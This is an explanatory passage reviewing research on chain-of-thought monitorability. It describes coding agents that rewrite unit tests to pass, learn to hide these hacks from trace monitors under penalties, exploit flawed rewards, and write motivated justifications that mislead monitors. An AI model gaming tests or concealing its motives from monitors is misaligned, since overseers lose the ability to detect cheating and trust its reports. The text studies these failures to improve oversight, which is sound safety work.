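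Suppose developers catch a coding agent writing that it will rewrite the tests, so they reward it only if the tests pass and a monitor finds nothing suspicious in the trace. In 16 attempts at one problem, the agent rewrites a test and says so six times, rewrites a test without saying so once, repairs the function three times and fails six times. The three repairs and the unmentioned rewrite earn the reward. By the formula given earlier for DeepSeek's training, these four attempts each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other 12 get −0.58. The agent becomes more likely to repair the function, but also more likely to rewrite tests without saying so. On a hard problem, an unmentioned rewrite may be the only way the agent can earn the reward.

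Baker and colleagues tried this on the weaker of their two agents, the one that could edit its tests, with a monitor that again read only the reasoning. The penalised agent cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions than an agent rewarded only for passing, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In a typical trace, the agent proposed a few repairs, mentioned some functions it wanted to double-check, and then changed a unit test so it passed trivially.

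The researchers noticed this only because they could count cheating without relying on the trace, by undoing the agent's changes to the tests. Developers without such a check would have seen the pass rate rise and the alarms stop, and might well have concluded that the penalty had worked.

The penalty does work for a while. Baker and colleagues compared it with leaving training alone and using the same monitor to discard flagged attempts afterwards, drawing up to 32 attempts per problem. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions and cheated no more than the unpenalised one. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheating began to climb quickly, while the unpenalised agent's stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the unpenalised agent often couldn't produce a single acceptable attempt in 32.

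This result shows that an agent can learn to make a simple forbidden edit without announcing it. It doesn't show that the original agent's announcements had no effect on its actions, because the penalty changed the network as well as the text. Baker and colleagues expect complicated hacks to be harder to carry out without writing about them, which is consistent with the argument from necessity.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 study, reproduced the effect on openly available models. It used short Python problems, which have honest solutions, and a task called Largest Island, in which only a hack earns the reward. The models again learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. Linear probes on the activations during the reasoning still had high recall after the models had learned to fool the text monitor, so the activations contained information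 about the hack that the traces hid. Probes are therefore a promising way to detect hacks in these models, but like HACKTRACE, they don't identify the motive. The study also found that hacking decoupled the activations during the reasoning from those during the answer, so a probe trained on one part may work poorly on the other.

### Traces that nobody penalised

A flawed reward may be enough to make traces uninformative, even without a penalty on the text. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy on a reward that matched the prompt and another on a reward that favoured something else. Both copies received the same prompts, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by spotting a planted hint.

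| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Hack rate with the correct reward | Hack rate with the flawed reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some of the 10 tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

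The ranges cover the three models. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each trace and judged whether the model was pursuing the task as stated. Its score is the product of two rates:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{flawed reward}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{correct reward})$$

A random monitor would score 0.25, according to the OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability*, which uses the same kind of measure. The average here was 0.17, but a score below 0.25 isn't necessarily worse than guessing. A monitor that flags 18% of the traces from the first group and none from the second scores 0.18, and all its flags are correct. The problem in this study was that the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average.

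In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In the judging task, they seldom mentioned which company's model had written which answer. Some programming traces shrank to phrases like "Output code", while others contained a draft of the flawed program, which the monitor could check. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a stronger monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised the average score by only 0.12 and didn't help in the judging task. This suggests that the information was mostly missing from the text, at least in that task.

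A trained habit best explains the overlong answers. Long answers earned reward whatever the trace had said about the limit, so training reinforced statements about obeying the limit along with the violations. Someone investigating one of these answers would probably decide that the model had tried to obey and miscounted, but the copy trained on the correct reward never exceeded the limit, so counting wasn't the difficulty.

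Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt to test whether the contradiction between prompt and reward caused the low scores. The average score on this task fell from 0.32 to 0.23, so the contradiction isn't necessary for low scores. One model's score rose from 0.34 to 0.51 because its traces listed more topics to cover, which the monitor took as a sign of a long answer. It is odd to call the other models unforthcoming here, since they hadn't been told about a limit and so had nothing to admit.

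Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found the same separation between reasoning and answer in two of their three environments. When training rewarded only the task, the traces came to look like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, followed by an answer that exploited a flaw in the scoring. One environment was a set of hard maths problems whose scorer accepted any negative number. The other asked the model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and rewarded anything that compiled, including statements with no content. The researchers had hinted at the negative-number trick in the prompt, so that result doesn't show how often a model would find it unaided.

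Penalising suspicious traces made monitoring less accurate in all three environments. In the third, a set of Python problems with two visible tests and one hidden test, the model cheated less for about 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to cheating once it could get past the monitor. On the maths problems, the penalty made traces more plausible but less faithful. A judge model rated them more complete than the unpenalised traces (3.3 against 2.1 out of 4), although they were more misleading about the hack.

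These results seem to contradict Baker and colleagues' baseline run, in which an unpenalised agent became more open about cheating as training went on. The likely explanation is that rewarding only results reinforces whatever the model was already writing when it found the hack. The OpenAI agent had been announcing its hacks, so training reinforced the announcements too. Yan and Hewitt's models had been discussing the prompt. Neither kind of text affected the score, so training did not correct it.

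### Telling the model what the reward favours

If models mostly reason about what is in the prompt, one remedy is to describe the reward there. Yan and Hewitt did this without assuming that anyone knew what was wrong with the reward. They first trained a model normally and saved its outputs and rewards along the way. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a selection of these and proposed eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. The researchers kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then restarted training from the original model, with that description in the prompt for half of the attempts. They left the description out when they updated the model on those attempts, so the model learned to mention what the reward favoured without being prompted.

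After this training, the monitor caught 85% of the hacks, up from 18%, and its average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The models wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms, especially in the judging task. The description of the correct reward in that task called for scores as close to a tie as possible, regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged models that correctly followed it.

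Description training may have given the models a new reason to hack instead of revealing why they already did. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from both kinds of training to the original, untrained model and let it write the answer. On the programming task, traces from description training made it hack 28 percentage points more often than ordinary traces did. So a plan to write buggy code can produce buggy code even in a model without the habit. The retrained model may have been following its written plan, whereas the first model hacked without one. On the word-limit task, description training also cut one model's hack rate from 100% to 45%, so it changed the model's behaviour as well as its wording. Traces from description training are therefore better evidence about the retrained model than about the first one.

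Anwar and colleagues tried a remedy that requires no description. They added a reward for traces that make the model's own output predictable. For each of 16 attempts at a problem $x$, with trace $z_i$ and output $o_i$, they computed:

$$\hat{I}_i = \log p(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and an average probability of 0.2 across all 16 traces, $\hat{I}_i$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely after any of the traces, $\hat{I}_i$ is zero and the trace gets no bonus. The researchers also adjusted for the length of the output and capped the bonus. With the bonus, the monitor stayed accurate even though the penalty for suspicious traces was still in place. The model stopped hacking on the Python problems, never started on the maths problems, and hacked less in Lean.

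A trace can make the output predictable without revealing the motive. If it contains a full draft of a program that returns the expected test values, the reader can predict the output almost with certainty but still doesn't know why the model cheated. Anwar and colleagues prove that monitoring requires a link between trace and output, but that this link doesn't guarantee monitoring will work. When they told a larger model that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, it wrote its answer into the trace at least twice in 55% of cases, up from 4%. The repetition looks like an attempt to score well with the evaluator, though a judge model found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of traces.

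### Reasons that accommodate a new instruction

Developers often correct a bad habit from training by adding an instruction. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, examined what a model writes when the instruction and the habit conflict. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in five settings. They rewarded compliance with harmful requests in one setting and a fixed preference in the other four, such as choosing risky options over safe ones or immediate payoffs over larger delayed ones. They then gave the model a list of principles that called for the opposite behavior.

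As training progressed, the models increasingly broke the principles and wrote as though they were following them. In one trace, the model argued that a racist essay would help combat racism by making people angry and so raising awareness. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored each trace from 1 (genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). One of the researchers scored 50 of the same traces and was within a point of the judge on 46.

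The study is useful for questions of motive because the experimenters created the models' preferences themselves. Models found reasons for whichever preference they had been trained towards, risk or safety, despite instructions to do the opposite. Training that damaged a small model's ability to reason could explain bad arguments, but it wouldn't produce this pattern. Outside the harmful-request setting, the prompt did make such reasoning easier by asking the model for its preferred answer before taking it through the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

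Howe and Carroll point out that a trace like this could be faithful. If the model did get from the principles to the risky option through a bad argument, the trace records that reasoning. It doesn't show that the model accepted the argument because training had rewarded the conclusion. To test whether the argument affected the recommendation, an experimenter could cut it from the trace and see whether the model still recommends the risky option.

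The justifications also misled a monitor. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B correctly flagged some answers as violations when it saw only the principles and the answer, but approved them when it also saw the reasoning. These cases became more common in all five settings during training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was misled by at most 2 in 60. A more capable monitor evidently helps with arguments this weak, but it may not help when the agent is also more capable, since Claude Opus 4.8 accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulated internet.

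Anthropic's training records showed no comparable rise in excuses over time. This doesn't directly contradict the other finding, since Anthropic didn't deliberately train its models towards one goal and then instruct them to pursue the opposite.

### Shaping a trace on request

An agent that wanted to hide its motive would have to control what it writes, and current models are bad at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, describes CoT-Control, a test that pairs more than 13,000 problems from established benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning trace. For example, a model might be told to write only in lowercase, to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or to add a given word to every sentence. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, which followed the instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces, depending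 on the model.

The models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it, so they had understood it. They followed it slightly better when told that someone was monitoring the trace. Larger models had more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold over the course of reinforcement learning.

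A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked would presumably find it hard to keep up a false story over hundreds of steps, so such failures are evidence against the idea that agents routinely write their traces for a reader. The test is only a proxy, as OpenAI acknowledges. Following a formatting rule differs from pursuing a hidden goal, and some features of a trace are easier to control than others.

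A model's limited ability to control its reasoning trace on request is also weak evidence about the effects of training. In OpenAI's earlier experiment, thousands of updates had made the penalised agent rarely write out its plan, so it didn't need to decide to leave the plan out in any one run. A model also doesn't need control to omit a hint that it never tended to mention. OpenAI similarly cautions that directly optimising the trace could still degrade monitorability, even if models can't control the trace on request. Low controllability therefore makes deliberate pretence less likely, but a trace can still be wrong about the motive in all the ways that don't require pretence.

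### Teaching a model to admit it

Training can also add admissions to a model's reasoning. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) took cases where Llama 3.1 8B had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning the model had written for the same question without the hint, so that it said the hint had changed the answer. They then trained the model on the edited reasoning, using two kinds of hint.

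Next came reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured the wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The model soon followed the hints almost every time, with or without the earlier training. What differed was how often it said so, here on the five kinds of hint that the edited traces hadn't covered:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Admissions before | Admissions after | Unadmitted hacks after, as a share of all answers |
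|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To admit using hints | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Reinforcement learning didn't reward admissions in any of these runs. It raised the admission rate a lot where the model already tended to admit things and left it low where the model didn't, which fits the explanation suggested above for OpenAI's unpenalised agent. The model trained to resist hints did worst, because it learned to follow them again and hardly ever mentioned them.

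Such an admission is evidence of motive only if the model makes it less often when the hint has no effect. Before reinforcement learning, when a new kind of hint was present but didn't affect the answer, the model correctly did not cite it as a reason 97% of the time. It also admitted a fair share of the cases where the hint did affect its answer, so its admissions were some evidence of why it answered as it did.

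Turpin and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model admits a real influence and how often it refrains from claiming a false one. Guessing gives 50%. On new hints, balanced accuracy rose from 68% to a peak of 77% during reinforcement learning. Later in training it fell to 57%, as the model came to mention the hint almost every time it saw one, whether or not the hint had influenced its answer. For example, a model that admits 98% of real influences and wrongly claims an influence in 84% of cases where there was none would score 57%. Late in training, the model's admissions were nearly always true, but only because the hints nearly always influenced its answers.

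The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often included both the hinted answer and the one the analysis supported, so a reader could see what the model would have answered without the hint. Later ones tended to consist only of "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." On questions with no hint, the model sometimes wrote that its "data" indicated an answer, or that it was biased towards one of the first options. Turpin and colleagues don't know whether the model invented this bias or really had it. Moving the option to the end of the list would be a simple test.

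So a trained admission can be a learned phrase and still be true. That may not matter to a developer who wants to catch cheating, since a model that always confesses will at least get its work checked. An investigator who wants to know the motive needs a model that admits to an influence when it was present and only then. Turpin and colleagues suspect that a more realistic mixture of training data, in which hints often have no effect, would prevent the late collapse. Their method has an advantage here over OpenAI's confession training, because they planted the hints and could test whether each one had changed the answer.

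Turpin and colleagues also see a risk in their method. Their hints were simple enough to exploit without reasoning, but if a hack does need reasoning, a model trained to write about hacks might find some that it would otherwise have missed. The training would then have contributed to the behaviour that the model admits.

### Exposed traces in commercial models

Companies know about these effects, and OpenAI has committed to not directly optimising the traces of its frontier models. Such a policy has proved difficult to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during training of Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet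 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

How much exposure changed the traces depends on where the reward came from. A reward based on running a program's tests would have been the same whatever the trace said. But if a model judged the quality or safety of the response, an agent that wrote "this is a hack" could have lost reward for writing it, much like the agent in OpenAI's experiment. A breakdown by type of reward would make the 8% figure far more informative.

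OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, reports no clear reduction in monitorability but says OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The affected models it lists include GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 mini, but not GPT-5.5. Redwood Research read an early draft, and its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* credits OpenAI with changing the post to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

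Training could also change the trace indirectly, which is harder to avoid. Baker and colleagues used their monitor's alarms to decide which flaws in the training environments to fix first. This removes the hacks that agents mention in their traces, while unmentioned hacks still earn reward. Agents could therefore slowly learn not to mention hacks, even if no reward depends on the trace. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this effect, but they mention it as a risk, along with penalties for long traces and ratings from users who see a summary of the reasoning.

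A lower monitorability score for a new model wouldn't by itself show that any of this had happened. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that scores tend to rise with the length of the trace, so a model might score lower only because it reasons more briefly. To attribute a change to training, a company would need two copies of one model that differ only in the reward, as Yan and Hewitt had. Retraining a frontier model without the exposed traces would be very expensive, but a company could deliberately repeat the error in one of two copies of a small model and compare what the copies write when they cheat.
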